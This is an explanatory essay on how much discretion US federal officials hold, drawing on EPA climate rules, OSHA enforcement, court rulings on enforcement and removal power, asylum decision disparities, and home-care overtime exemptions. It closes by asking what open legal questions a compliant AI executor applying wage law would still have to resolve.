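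The Supreme Court had already limited what the Administrator may consider under the words "in his judgment" in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Under President George W. Bush, EPA had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, partly because it preferred voluntary programs and did not want to weaken the President's position in negotiations with other countries. The Court held 5–4 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act and that EPA could not rely on these reasons. The majority wrote that the word "judgment" was "not a roving license to ignore the statutory text". The Administrator had to base his judgment on whether the gases contribute to dangerous pollution, or explain why the science was too uncertain to decide.

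In 2026 EPA relied mainly on a legal argument. It said that this part of the Act covers pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, as smog does, not gases that harm them by warming the planet. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, arguing that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted EPA to decide how the country should respond to climate change. Law360's *EPA's Climate Retreat Sidelined As Justices Weigh State Torts* describes the administration as renouncing its authority over greenhouse gases.

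The legal case for the 2009 finding is strong under existing precedent. *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) concerned the same provision and the same gases, and an appeals court upheld the finding in 2012. The Act's definition of "welfare" also includes effects on climate. EPA can answer that the 2007 majority never decided whether the gases endanger anyone, and that the Court has since become much more skeptical of claims that old statutes grant large powers. But the justices would find it difficult to accept EPA's reading without at least narrowing the 2007 decision.

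EPA also argued that limiting emissions from American vehicles would be "futile" because it would make too little difference to the global climate. Whether that reason holds depends partly on facts, such as how much those vehicles emit, and partly on whether the Act lets EPA refuse to reduce a harm because the reduction would be small. In the 2007 case, the justices rejected a similar argument when deciding whether Massachusetts could sue, noting that governments usually deal with large problems a step at a time.

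EPA's 2009 finding and its rescission differ mostly over the best reading of the Act. EPA's main argument for the rescission implies that the 2009 finding was unlawful from the beginning, and if that argument is wrong, the rescission loses its main support. Both decisions could be lawful only if EPA has power over greenhouse gases and may also decline to use it, for instance because the effect would be too small. The gap between regulating greenhouse gases from every new car and regulating them from none is therefore a poor measure of how much discretion the words "in his judgment" give.

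EPA could have tried to use that discretion by finding that greenhouse gases are not dangerous. This would have contradicted its 2009 findings, and under *Fox* it would have needed a detailed justification. When EPA proposed the rescission, it relied on a draft report by a small group of scientists who doubt the mainstream view of climate change. In the final rule, EPA said it no longer relied on the report, and it replaced the analysis behind the futility argument. The challengers complain that the public had no chance to examine the replacement's methods and data. Menton (2026) quotes their complaint in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* and calls it trivial.

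Their objection could succeed even if the futility argument is sound, because an agency must give the public a fair chance to comment on the analysis behind a rule. Environmental and health groups also sued in June over the procedure EPA followed, as Chemnick reported in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*.

The main case in the D.C. Circuit has moved slowly. The first challengers sued on February 18, 2026, and dozens more joined them, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026). In March, 25 states asked to join on EPA's side in the West Virginia Attorney General's *Motion of States of West Virginia, Kentucky, and 23 Other States* (2026). On July 29, about 20 other states, several large cities, and environmental groups asked the judges to pause the case so that EPA would have to redo part of its analysis. By mid-August the judges had not scheduled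 arguments on whether the rescission is lawful, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a complaint about the delay on Watts Up With That?, a blog that supports the rescission.

Menton, who also supports it, suspects that the challengers want to delay a decision until a new President can reverse course in 2029. The timing matters because if the Supreme Court adopts EPA's reading before then, a later Administrator would have no power to limit greenhouse gases under this provision, even if certain that they endanger the public.

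## How much discretion lies outside rulemaking?

Officials make most of their decisions without writing a rule such as EPA's soot limit. They choose which factories to inspect, whether to fine an owner or send a warning, which clinics to fund and which applicants to believe. Courts seldom review choices about enforcement and spending, and they review decisions on individual claims one at a time.

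### More workplaces than inspectors

OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, carried out 30,273 inspections in the year to September 2025. *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* (Gaulin, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, counted 618 federal inspectors in 2026 and estimated that they would need 191 years to visit every workplace under federal OSHA's jurisdiction once. States that run their own programs employ another 1,033 inspectors.

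These figures give a rough idea of what full enforcement would take. To visit every workplace in one year instead of 191, federal OSHA would need

618 × 191 ≈ 118,000 inspectors

Even an annual inspection is a modest standard, because it catches only the violations an inspector can find that day. Congress requires two inspections a year at surface mines and four at underground ones. To match the surface-mine rate, OSHA would need about 236,000 inspectors, as well as lawyers to handle cases in which employers contested their fines.

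Even if only one workplace in twenty were dangerous enough to need an annual visit, OSHA would need about 5,900 inspectors, almost ten times as many as it has. An official who wanted to enforce the whole law would therefore have to choose which workplaces to inspect first.

Other people partly determine which workplaces OSHA inspects. Complaints, injuries, deaths and referrals prompted 16,311 of its 2025 inspections. OSHA chose the other 13,962 through programs aimed at known hazards such as heat, silica dust and falls. Better targeting can find more violations per visit. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas 2024) describes a trial in which a machine-learning tool did this for EPA's hazardous-waste inspections. Even with better targeting, someone still has to decide which hazards matter most.

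An agency can cut inspections without changing safety standards or taking public comments, though employers then have less reason to fear getting caught. OSHA's total inspections fell 13 percent from the year before, and the inspections it initiated itself fell 19 percent. The Trump administration's budget proposal planned only 24,929 inspections for fiscal year 2026, according to ISHN's *Workplace safety news OSHA inspections drop*.

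### Refusing to enforce

The main case on such choices is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Oklahoma and Texas planned to execute prisoners by lethal injection, using drugs that the FDA had approved for medical use but not for executions. The prisoners argued that untrained staff might cause them a slow and painful death, and asked the FDA to require warnings, seize the drugs from prisons and recommend prosecuting the suppliers. The FDA refused, saying that it doubted it had jurisdiction and that it normally acted against unapproved uses only when there was a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud.

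An appeals court ordered the FDA to reconsider, but the Supreme Court reversed. The APA exempts from review any action "committed to agency discretion by law", which the justices had read to cover actions under statutes so broad that a court has "no law to apply". They now presumed that a refusal to enforce is exempt too. An agency has to weigh the strength of a case against its other priorities and its budget, and judges are poorly placed to do that. The justices also compared the decision to a prosecutor's choice not to indict, and reasoned that an agency usually doesn't coerce anyone when it declines to act.

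The last reason is little comfort to the person who asked for help, because a worker on an unguarded roof can suffer more from a missed inspection than the employer would from a fine.

Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the FDA should win but objected to the presumption against reviewing refusals to enforce. He would have let judges review them, but with deference when an agency was choosing how to spend limited resources. His approach would have worked well in the prisoners' case, because the FDA had given written reasons that a court could check. It would be harder to apply to the many small refusals that Justice William Brennan pointed out agencies make every day.

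The presumption does not hold if Congress sets guidelines for enforcement. In a 1975 case about a union election, the Court had allowed review because the statute specified when the Secretary of Labor must act. It provided that the Secretary "shall investigate" a member's complaint and "shall" sue on finding probable cause of a violation. But "shall" does not always create such a duty. The food and drug law provides that violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined, and the justices refused to read this as an order to prosecute every violator. The same law lets officials respond to a minor violation with a written warning if they believe that serves the public interest.

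The Court also left open whether judges could review a refusal based only on a mistaken belief that the agency lacks jurisdiction, or a policy so extreme that it amounts to "an abdication of its statutory responsibilities". Brennan added to this list refusals to enforce a regulation still in effect and decisions made in return for a bribe. These exceptions would allow review of an agency that abandoned a law, but probably not of one that enforced it a third less than before.

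### Who may sue over a "shall"

Even a statute that plainly orders enforcement may not help the people who want it enforced. Federal immigration law provides that the Department of Homeland Security "shall" arrest certain noncitizens when they leave prison or receive a final removal order. In 2021 the department told its officers to prioritize suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and people who had recently entered unlawfully. Texas and Louisiana sued, and a trial judge found that the policy was unlawful and cost the states money for prisons and social services.

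In *United States v. Texas* (2023), eight U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that Texas and Louisiana could not sue over the Department of Homeland Security's priorities for immigration arrests. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five of them that courts do not traditionally hear complaints that the government should arrest or prosecute more people. He noted that the department lacked the resources to arrest everyone the law covered, and that all five administrations of the previous 27 years had set priorities for the same reason.

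Kavanaugh stressed that the Court was not deciding whether the policy was legal. Even if the department was violating the statute, the states would have to look to Congress and the voters for a remedy. The case shows that administrators can have more discretion in practice than the law gives them.

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Barrett, thought that the states had suffered a real injury but that no available order could fix it. Congress had barred lower courts from ordering officials to carry out these immigration provisions, and striking down the priorities would leave each officer just as free to decide whom to arrest. He also asked why Massachusetts could sue in 2007 over EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases, since that refusal coerced nobody either. The majority limited its ruling to arrests and prosecutions, but Gorsuch had a point that the President's duty to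 execute the laws isn't limited that way. The Regulatory Review's *Standing and Vacatur in U.S v. Texas* calls several aspects of the justices' reasoning "puzzling and potentially transformative".

The result might differ if Congress expressly allowed particular people to sue and judges to order more arrests, if the government stopped enforcing a law altogether, or if a policy gave people work permits or other benefits as well as sparing them arrest. People whom the government prosecutes can still object that it singled them out unconstitutionally.

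Deadlines are easier to enforce. When EPA missed its deadline for deciding which areas violate its soot limit, a court ordered it to decide. Such an order does not usually tell the agency what to decide.

The federal mine safety agency has almost no discretion over how often it inspects mines, according to *COVID-19* (2023), an audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General. Yet the agency missed nearly 1,600 required inspections from fiscal years 2018 through 2021 while reporting that it had completed almost all of them, according to Mondaq's *MSHA faces significant challenges in meeting its mandate to protect miners*. Whistleblowers also reported that it was not inspecting mines in the Pacific territories. After an employee refused to go along, another official changed the mines' recorded status, Government Executive (2025) reported. Officials had no lawful discretion to skip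 these inspections, but a fixed timetable protects miners only if someone checks that inspectors follow it.

### Waivers

Officials can also release someone from a legal duty. The section of the Clean Air Act that ties emission limits to the best-performing 12 percent of plants lets the President exempt a plant for up to two years at a time. The President must determine that the technology to meet the standard is unavailable and that the exemption serves national security.

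A factory with a valid exemption is not breaking the law, but one that EPA has only decided not to pursue still is, and a later administration may take action against it. Courts can also review some waivers more readily than decisions not to enforce. The Supreme Court, for example, reviewed and rejected the student debt plan. Courts would probably defer more, though, to a waiver that depends on a finding about national security.

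### Money without instructions

Congress often gives an agency a lump sum for a broad purpose and lets the agency decide how to divide it. From 1978 to 1985 the Indian Health Service used part of its budget to treat children with disabilities in the Southwest. A staff of 11 to 16 people, based in Albuquerque, made monthly visits to Native communities, including the Navajo and Hopi reservations. In August 1985, when the program was serving 426 children, the Service ended the treatment by memorandum and reassigned the staff to help programs nationwide.

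Some of the children sued, and in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. No statute mentioned the program. The Service had repeatedly told Congress about it, and a House committee had praised its "continued success", but neither created a legal obligation. The justices reasoned that the purpose of a lump sum is to let an agency adapt to changing circumstances. They also ruled that the Service did not have to take public comments before ending the program.

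Under the ruling, an agency must follow conditions that Congress writes into the statute itself, but not directions in a committee report. In its 2026 budget request, for example, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) proposed deleting the words "not less than $10,537,000 for State assistance grants". The deletion would let MSHA give the states less than that amount, or nothing, while keeping its power to make the grants.

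Lawrence's *Second-Class Administrative Law* (2024) argues that the Court invented the tradition of leaving such decisions alone, and that people who depend on spending programs lose the ordinary protection against arbitrary government. The 1993 opinion gives the historical argument some support, since it relied partly on an appeals court ruling only nine years old. The practical argument for the rule is stronger. Any program that loses money has disappointed beneficiaries, and a judge who restored one program would have to take the money from another. Still, a court would not have to decide how to divide the whole health budget to ask an agency why it had stopped treating 426 children.

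### The same standard, different judges

Some of the best evidence on individual decisions comes from asylum cases. An applicant must have suffered persecution, or have a well-founded fear of it, because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. Immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, apply this standard in every case.

The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research center at Syracuse University, uses court records to calculate how often each immigration judge denies asylum. Each edition covers six years and includes only judges who made at least 100 decisions in one court. The edition covering the six years through September 2024 had 823 reports from 66 courts. The gap between judges was widest in San Francisco, where one denied 1.3 percent of claims and another denied 91.6 percent, according to Punjab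 Outlook's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*.

Chance can't explain a gap of 90 points. A judge who decided 100 evenly balanced claims might land ten points above or below 50 percent by luck, but not forty. Differences in the cases explain some of the gap. TRAC (2025) notes that judges hear different types of cases, that some applicants are in detention, and that nationality and access to a lawyer also appear to affect the outcome. Comparing judges in the same city removes only some of these differences, because one judge may handle mostly detained applicants. San Francisco is the extreme case, so its gap overstates how much the choice of judge matters elsewhere. Even if differences in the cases accounted for two thirds of that gap, 30 points would remain.

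Results have changed just as sharply over time. Immigration judges granted asylum to 38.2 percent of applicants in August 2024 and 19.2 percent a year later, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). The decline began under President Biden, and TRAC found no visible break in the trend when President Trump took office. The Washington Examiner's *Asylum denial rates reach all-time high under Trump* (2026) reported that judges were denying 94 percent of claims by June 2026, up from 50 percent two years earlier.

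Congress did not change the definition of persecution in those two years. Immigration policy changed, as did the judges, and the mix of applicants may have changed too. More than 200 judges left or were dismissed in 2025 and early 2026, and the administration removed some who had often granted asylum, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*. TRAC's figures can't separate these causes.

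Appeals do little to make judges consistent, because a reviewing court looks at one record at a time and defers heavily to the findings of fact. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the court might uphold one judge's denial of a claim that another judge could lawfully have granted.

The end of Chevron deference affects very little of this discretion. Appeals judges can now decide for themselves what "persecution" means, and immigration judges must follow them, but an immigration judge who disbelieves the applicant will deny the claim however the word is defined. TRAC (2026) counted more than 14,000 asylum decisions in June 2026, compared with 111 appeals court decisions in Craig's six-month sample.

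The number of decisions officials make doesn't measure their discretion, since one pollution limit can affect more people than a year of asylum cases. But officials also choose how far to enforce that limit and nearly every other rule in force. Enforcement discretion, which courts review least, may therefore be the largest kind. For example, *Loper Bright* gives roofers no way to challenge OSHA's choice to inspect a foundry instead of their building site.

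## Who directs the use of delegated discretion?

Congress usually gives a power to one named official. It told the EPA Administrator to set the soot limit and the Secretary of the Interior to decide how to protect threatened species. But career staff, political appointees, the White House, members of Congress and judges all influence what that official does. The President's influence has grown the most since 2025. In February 2025, President Trump ordered everyone in the executive branch to follow his and the Attorney General's reading of the law. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 29, 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he may also fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, though Congress had protected them from dismissal over policy.

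### How officials work out what a statute allows

*Working with Statutes* (2025), by the law professors Bernstein and Rodríguez, reports on 39 interviews with political appointees and career civil servants from 11 agencies. Many of the officials started with a problem or a goal and then looked for the authority to act on it, rather than starting with what a statute's words meant. In one agency, staff noticed that nobody had used a particular statutory term in 40 years and asked what they could do with it.

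The statutory text could still prevent political appointees from adopting the policies they wanted. One appointee arrived at an agency certain that it could adopt a particular policy, but found no authority for it after studying the statute and the agency's past practice.

Agency lawyers usually check the statute, while scientists, economists and program staff work on the policy. One subject-matter expert admitted never having read the agency's Act. Another official recalled colleagues grumbling that "the darn lawyers are slowing us down".

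*Loper Bright* depends on distinguishing law from policy. Bernstein and Rodríguez conclude that nobody can do this consistently, and some of their evidence supports them. One official told them it was hard to identify the best interpretation of a statute without thinking about policy. Another said that if two fair readings of a provision would achieve the same goal but one would put a huge burden on somebody, the agency would naturally prefer the other. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge is supposed to choose between those readings on legal grounds.

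Yet the officials also distinguished between what the agency may do and what it should do. One said that once the agency has decided what it may do, "the statute is no longer answering the question". Officials therefore still use the distinction in their daily work, at least roughly. The interviews mainly cast doubt on the idea that an agency settles the law before turning to policy.

Officials often relied on a sense of their agency's mission when choosing within the range the lawyers allowed. Staff at the Mine Safety and Health Administration, for instance, resolved doubts in favor of miners' safety, which they understood to be Congress's instruction. A mission helps less when a law has competing aims. Making a benefit easier to claim, for example, will get it to more people who qualify but also to more who don't.

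Political appointees bring a new administration's goals and make many of the important decisions. Career staff stay longer, know how the statute has worked in practice, and can slow or advance an appointee's ideas. The officials gave different accounts of how much appointees matter. One said that a new administration brings changes "at the edges", while core activities stay much the same. Another said that the reading of an unclear provision depends entirely on who holds the relevant posts. The type of agency may explain part of the difference, since the first official was describing an independent agency, where the President could not simply replace the leadership.

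### Pressure from outside the agency

Members of Congress often try to influence how an agency carries out a law they have already passed. For example, one official helped draft a bill that excluded a group of organizations from a cost reporting system. The organizations found out too late to change the text and complained to two senators, who then said on the Senate floor that the law included them. The official thought their statements had "zero meaning", because the agency had to follow the text.

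Congress has more leverage when an agency needs something from it. For example, Congress once required the government to screen all cargo entering the country, which proved impossible. The agencies got waivers year after year and asked the responsible committee what partial measures would satisfy it. This gave one committee a say over a standard that Congress as a whole had set.

The White House mostly influenced agencies through its appointees' general sense of what the President wanted, but it sometimes involved itself in details. White House staff questioned one official about very small parts of a proposed rule more than a thousand pages long. The Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the President's staff, also reviews important rules before agencies issue them. Officials looked for the best policy they thought would pass its review.

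Judges influence many decisions that never reach them, because agencies are cautious about being sued. Counts of court rulings do not measure this caution. Agency lawyers estimated how likely a lawsuit was and how likely the agency was to lose, and the person in charge decided how much risk to take. After an agency had lost several cases under one provision, its lawyers worried about any new question about that provision.

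Bernstein and Rodríguez also cite West and Raso's study of what prompted 276 rules on the government's agenda in 2007. Statutes required 34 percent of them, the President prompted 3 percent, courts ordered 3 percent, and agencies started the other 60 percent on their own initiative. The 3 percent probably understates the President's influence, since a rule that a presidential appointee chose to write could count as the agency's own. The figures don't show who decided the rules' content.

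Interviews can show that a practice exists and how officials explain it, but not how common it is or which influence matters most. Bernstein and Rodríguez spoke to a few dozen volunteers out of some two million federal employees. People who agree to be interviewed are probably more reflective than their colleagues, and they may want to look good. The researchers tried to limit these biases by asking about events rather than opinions and by focusing on points where people in different jobs agreed. Bernstein and Rodríguez argue that officials are loyal above all to the statutes they administer. The interviews are good evidence that these officials saw their duty that way, but weaker evidence that they acted on it under pressure.

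The official record would not settle the matter either, because an agency publishes the best reasons for its decision rather than an account of how it decided. When Bernstein and Rodríguez looked up many of the rules in the Federal Register, they found little sign of the process the officials had described.

The officials were also describing a government in which Chevron deference still applied and the White House seldom dictated results.

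### The order of February 2025

Since 1981, a White House office has reviewed the most costly rules of ordinary executive agencies. Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed on February 18, 2025, extended that review to many independent agencies. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) supports presidential oversight of these agencies' rules, though it calls the wider consequences of the *Slaughter* decision "mixed and potentially troubling".

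The order also bound every executive branch employee to the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General. An employee may not present a conflicting interpretation as the government's position, whether in a regulation, in guidance or in court, unless one of them permits it.

A single legal position helps the government avoid contradicting itself in different courts about what a word means. But the agency lawyers in the interviews worked out most questions themselves, considering what a court would accept. Under the order, the President can tell them that a statute allows more or less than they thought.

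### Why the Court let the President fire commissioners

Congress designed the FTC to change slowly. It has five seats with staggered seven-year terms, and no party may hold more than three. By statute, the President could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". If nobody left early, the number of seats that came open during one presidential term would be about

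5 ÷ 7 × 4 ≈ 3

A new President could therefore choose the chair at once but might have to wait most of a term to fill a majority of the seats.

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The lower courts sided with her under *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had upheld limits on the president's power to remove FTC commissioners. The Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

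Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, who must rely on other officers to help carry out the laws. If he can't remove them, Roberts argued, they can use his power against his wishes, and voters can't fairly hold him responsible for the result. With one person in charge, the people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". Roberts also relied on history, especially the First Congress's decision in 1789 to treat the removal of department heads as the President's power.

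In 1935 the Court thought that the FTC was merely assisting Congress when it filled in the details of a general standard. Roberts rejected this, reasoning that an agency that decides which business practices are "unfair or deceptive" is executing the law and so using the President's power. On this view, almost any delegation to an agency is indirectly a delegation to the President.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, answered that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that it protects other values besides accountability to the President, including stability and impartiality. Congress may balance these values against one another. The FTC already responded to elections, since Presidents picked its chair and influenced its budget, and its priorities shifted between administrations. Congress had also relied on the 1935 ruling to create dozens of similar agencies,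 including the ones that oversee nuclear power and dangerous consumer products.

She pointed out that Congress's other safeguards depend on this one. The limit of three seats per party does little if the President can fire every member from the other party. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two members, and neither was a Democrat.

Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but warned that independent agencies still have broad powers that Congress may have given them only because the President could not easily control them. Now "the pen ultimately rests in the President's hand". The President can also use several agencies together. In Gorsuch's example, a company that fends off an FCC investigation might then face an FTC rule against one of its trade practices. Since a President would probably veto any attempt to take the powers back, Gorsuch wants the Court to enforce stricter limits on delegation.

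He admits that his account of Congress's motives is uncertain, because Congress has also given sweeping powers to agencies whose heads the President could always fire. EPA is one of these agencies, so the ruling does not change who controls the soot limit.

The majority set the Federal Reserve apart because it may belong to a separate tradition that began with the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without full presidential control, but said that its opinion should not be read as deciding the question. According to Sotomayor's dissent, the Court accepted that removal protection is permissible for agencies in this tradition in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a dispute over Trump's attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor.

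She asked why the exception should stop at monetary policy, and what it means for the Federal Reserve's other work. For example, the Federal Reserve can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, and it wrote the cap on card fees that an appeals court struck down in 2026. Those powers look much like the FTC's. The majority had a practical reason to protect the central bank, but its historical test doesn't settle how to treat an agency that both sets monetary policy and regulates.

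### Democratic control or concentrated power

Supporters of the ruling think presidential direction makes discretion democratic. Someone has to fill in a vague statute using their own values, and a President at least has to win an election. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, illustrates their point. According to Gorsuch, he owed his post to party loyalty, and perhaps to his ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had hurt. He was unelected, but the law protected him from removal by a newly elected President.

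Opponents reply that Congress deliberately spread these choices among people with different terms and from different parties, and that the ruling gives them to one person. Elections are also a crude way to control these choices. Candidates differ on hundreds of issues, so hardly anyone will vote based on the size of the FCC's phone discount for poor households, and a President in a second term can't run again.

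The accountability argument is strongest for large, visible policies such as the tariffs. It is much weaker for a decision to investigate one company, where the danger is favoritism and the public may never learn why the agency acted. Businesses also lose some ability to plan. In *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term Means*, the law firm Epstein Becker Green tells its health care clients to expect FTC enforcement to swing more sharply between administrations.

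Bernstein and Rodríguez doubt that even a determined President could direct regulation across the whole government. If they are right, much of the new power will go to White House staff and appointees who try to guess what the President wants, and voters know little about these people. But a President needs less time and knowledge to stop agencies from acting than to run them well. Bernstein and Rodríguez accept that a President who doesn't want a law carried out could probably do a lot to prevent it by cutting or controlling the workforce.

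### When an order and the statute diverge

Most presidential instructions create no legal conflict. Suppose the evidence supports any soot limit from 8 to 11 micrograms, the Administrator prefers 9, and the President wants 11. The President's instruction is lawful, and an Administrator who won't follow it can resign or be fired.

The Administrator still has to justify 11 on health grounds. A President's preference can determine which lawful option the agency picks, but under *Massachusetts v. EPA* it can't replace the reasons Congress required.

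*Slaughter* also did not decide whether a President may personally make a decision that Congress assigned to somebody else. This matters less when the President can replace an official who refuses to carry out his wishes. In 1833 President Jackson wanted to withdraw the government's deposits from the Second Bank of the United States. Congress had left that decision to the Treasury Secretary, William Duane, who refused. Jackson fired Duane, and Duane's successor gave the order. The refusal only delayed the withdrawal and brought Jackson some public criticism.

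Under the 2025 order, an official who thinks an instruction violates the statute can argue against it internally but can't present the contrary reading as the government's position. Federal law protects most career employees from punishment for refusing an instruction that would require them to break the law. But an employee who refuses could still be punished, because a court or board may later decide that the instruction was legal. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears such claims, is among the agencies that Sotomayor expects to lose their independence. In 2026, as Gorsuch noted, the administration moved to take ordinary job protection away from tens of thousands more positions that it classed as policy-related.

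The President's reading of a statute binds executive branch employees but not judges. The D.C. Circuit, for example, upheld the soot limit even though EPA itself did not want it upheld. Once a court orders an agency to act, officials must obey the judgment even if the Attorney General reads the statute differently.

This check works only if someone has standing to sue, and Texas and Louisiana lacked it in the dispute over immigration arrests. So if a President tells officers that "shall" in a statute leaves them a choice, a court might never decide whether that reading is right.

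## What would a compliant AI executor have to decide?

A compliant AI executor is an AI system that faithfully carries out statutes and lawful orders and has no policy aims of its own. Suppose the Labor Department assigned one to apply federal wage law to people who care for the elderly and disabled at home, with no instruction except to carry out the statute. The executor would have to decide which of these workers must get overtime pay, because Congress never settled that question.

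### The home-care exemptions

The Fair Labor Standards Act requires employers to pay a minimum wage, plus overtime to employees who work more than 40 hours a week. In 1974 Congress extended the Act to all domestic workers and created two exemptions, according to the Department of Labor's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Addressing the FLSA's Exemption of Employees Who Provide* (2025). The companionship exemption removes both requirements for employees who provide "companionship services" to people who can't care for themselves. The live-in exemption removes only the overtime requirement, for domestic workers who live in the household where they work.

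Congress did not define "companionship services" but left the Secretary of Labor to define and delimit the exemption's terms by regulation. The Supreme Court cited this provision in *Loper Bright* as an example of an express delegation. The Department has used this power in opposite ways. Its 1975 rule let employers outside the household, such as home-care agencies, claim both exemptions. In *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule for the companionship exemption, holding that the Act did not expressly say whether agencies could claim it and that Congress had told the Department to work out such details.

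In 2013 the Department changed its position. Under a rule that took effect in 2015, agencies can claim neither exemption. A family that hires a companion directly can still claim the companionship exemption, but only if care, such as help with washing and dressing, takes up no more than 20 percent of the worker's hours. The Department explained that in the 1970s people with serious needs mostly went into nursing homes, whereas many now stay at home and rely on more skilled workers.

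On July 2, 2025, the Department proposed returning to the 1975 rules because it was concerned that its 2013 rule did not reflect the best interpretation of the Act and made care more expensive. Bloomberg Law's *DOL Halts Enforcement of Home Care Minimum Wage, OT Protections* (2025) reported that three weeks later the Department told its investigators to stop enforcing the 2013 rule. The Department's 2026 agenda lists the change at the "Final Rule Stage", according to the National Law Review, but no final rule appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the 2013 rule is still law.

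For an aide who works long weeks, the difference is substantial. Suppose she earns $14 an hour and works 60 hours. Overtime at one and a half times her normal rate brings her weekly pay to

40 × $14 + 20 × $21 = $980

Without overtime she earns $840. Agencies employed at most about 3.7 million such workers in 2023, according to a Department estimate quoted in PolicyRisk's *Labor Department Looks to Bring Back 1975 Domestic Worker Rules*. Far fewer would lose pay, since many aides don't work more than 40 hours a week. The new rule also wouldn't override state wage laws, as the law firm Goldberg Segalla's *Significant Wage Requirement Changes Could Be Coming for Providers of Companion Services* notes.

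### What Congress settled

Andrew Rogers, who heads the Department's Wage and Hour Division, told a payroll conference that regulations should "explain, clarify and implement statutory requirements" without extending them, according to Thomson Reuters' *DOL Wage and Hour Chief Outlines 2026 Priorities*. A compliant executor's approach would be much like this. It works for the 40-hour threshold but not for companionship services. Congress made the Department's definition part of that exemption, so there is no complete requirement to explain until somebody writes the definition.

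| Choice | What Congress fixed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Labor, by regulation | How often to revisit the decision |
| Which clients | People unable to care for themselves because of age or infirmity | How much help a person must need |
| Which work | "Companionship services" within domestic service | How much care a companion may give: 20 percent of hours, or some other limit |
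| Which employers | Nothing explicit | Whether agencies may claim the exemptions |
| Which evidence | Nothing explicit | Which studies to trust, and how much proof a change needs |
| Whose interests, with what weight | A general aim of covering more workers, and an exemption that cuts against it | How to balance aides, clients, families, agencies and public budgets |
| When | No deadline for revising the rule | How long employers get to adjust, and what to enforce in the meantime |

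The employer question is the biggest, and courts agree that the Department may decide it for the companionship exemption. In January 2026 the Third Circuit upheld an award of nearly $1.1 million to one agency's workers on that ground (Bloomberg Law, *Home Health Care Company Stuck With $1.1 Million Wage Case Loss*, 2026). The live-in exemption is harder, because Congress did not expressly give anyone the power to define its terms.

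Three judges considered that problem in the Sixth Circuit's *U.S. Dep't of Labor v. Americare Healthcare Services* (2026). The Department of Labor had sued Americare, an Ohio agency, for unpaid overtime. All of Americare's aides live with their clients, and at least 95 percent look after their own relatives. Two judges held that the Department's power to define companionship services extends to the live-in exemption where the two exemptions overlap, so it covers live-in companions but not live-in butlers. Judge John Bush reached the same result for a different reason. The Department may define "domestic service", a term that appears in both exemptions, and Bush thought its definition, including the exclusion of agencies, applies wherever the term appears.

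Americare Healthcare Services rejects both theories. In its *Application for an Extension of Time in Which to File a Petition* (2026), it told the Supreme Court that the live-in exemption has a single best meaning, covers "any employee" who fits its description, and leaves the Department no discretion. A live-in nanny who works for an agency would get overtime under Bush's reading but not under Americare's, and the majority's reasoning doesn't cover her case. An AI executor would have to choose a reading before it could calculate her pay.

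It would also have to account for how the exemptions interact. If it barred agencies from only the companionship exemption, they could claim the live-in exemption instead, and live-in companions would still get no overtime.

The evidence is also disputed. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Supports DOL's Rescission of Companion Care Rule* (2025) argues that the Department underestimated what the 2013 rule would cost small firms. PHI (2025), a group that campaigns for better home-care jobs, accuses the Department of citing evidence selectively in its 2025 proposal. An AI could read all the studies, perhaps more impartially than either group, but it would still have to decide how much proof to require before changing a rule, much as two EPA Administrators did when they set different soot limits.

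The people who receive care have different interests. The Department expects that repealing the 2013 rule could lower their costs, but the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (2025), an organization run by autistic people, opposes repeal. Cheaper care would help a client who can't afford enough hours, but it could harm a client who depends on a trusted aide if that aide leaves for a better-paid job.

In enforcing the overtime rule, the executor would also have to spot schemes that offset overtime pay with lower hourly rates, and decide how much effort to spend on them. From September 2019 Americare paid overtime but varied each aide's hourly rate with the length of the week, so that average hourly pay stayed the same. In the example above, an agency could lower the aide's rate to $12 in a 60-hour week. She would then receive 40 × $12 + 20 × $18 = $840, the same as she earned without overtime pay.

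### Rules for the open questions

The Department could give the executor a general rule for questions the statute leaves open. One obvious rule is to follow the President, especially since *Slaughter* strengthened the President's power to fire officials who exercise delegated authority. This rule assumes that Congress, when it named the Secretary, was content for the President to make the choice, and that the President has made one. Few Presidents have probably had a view on whether companions should spend 20 or 30 percent of their time on care.

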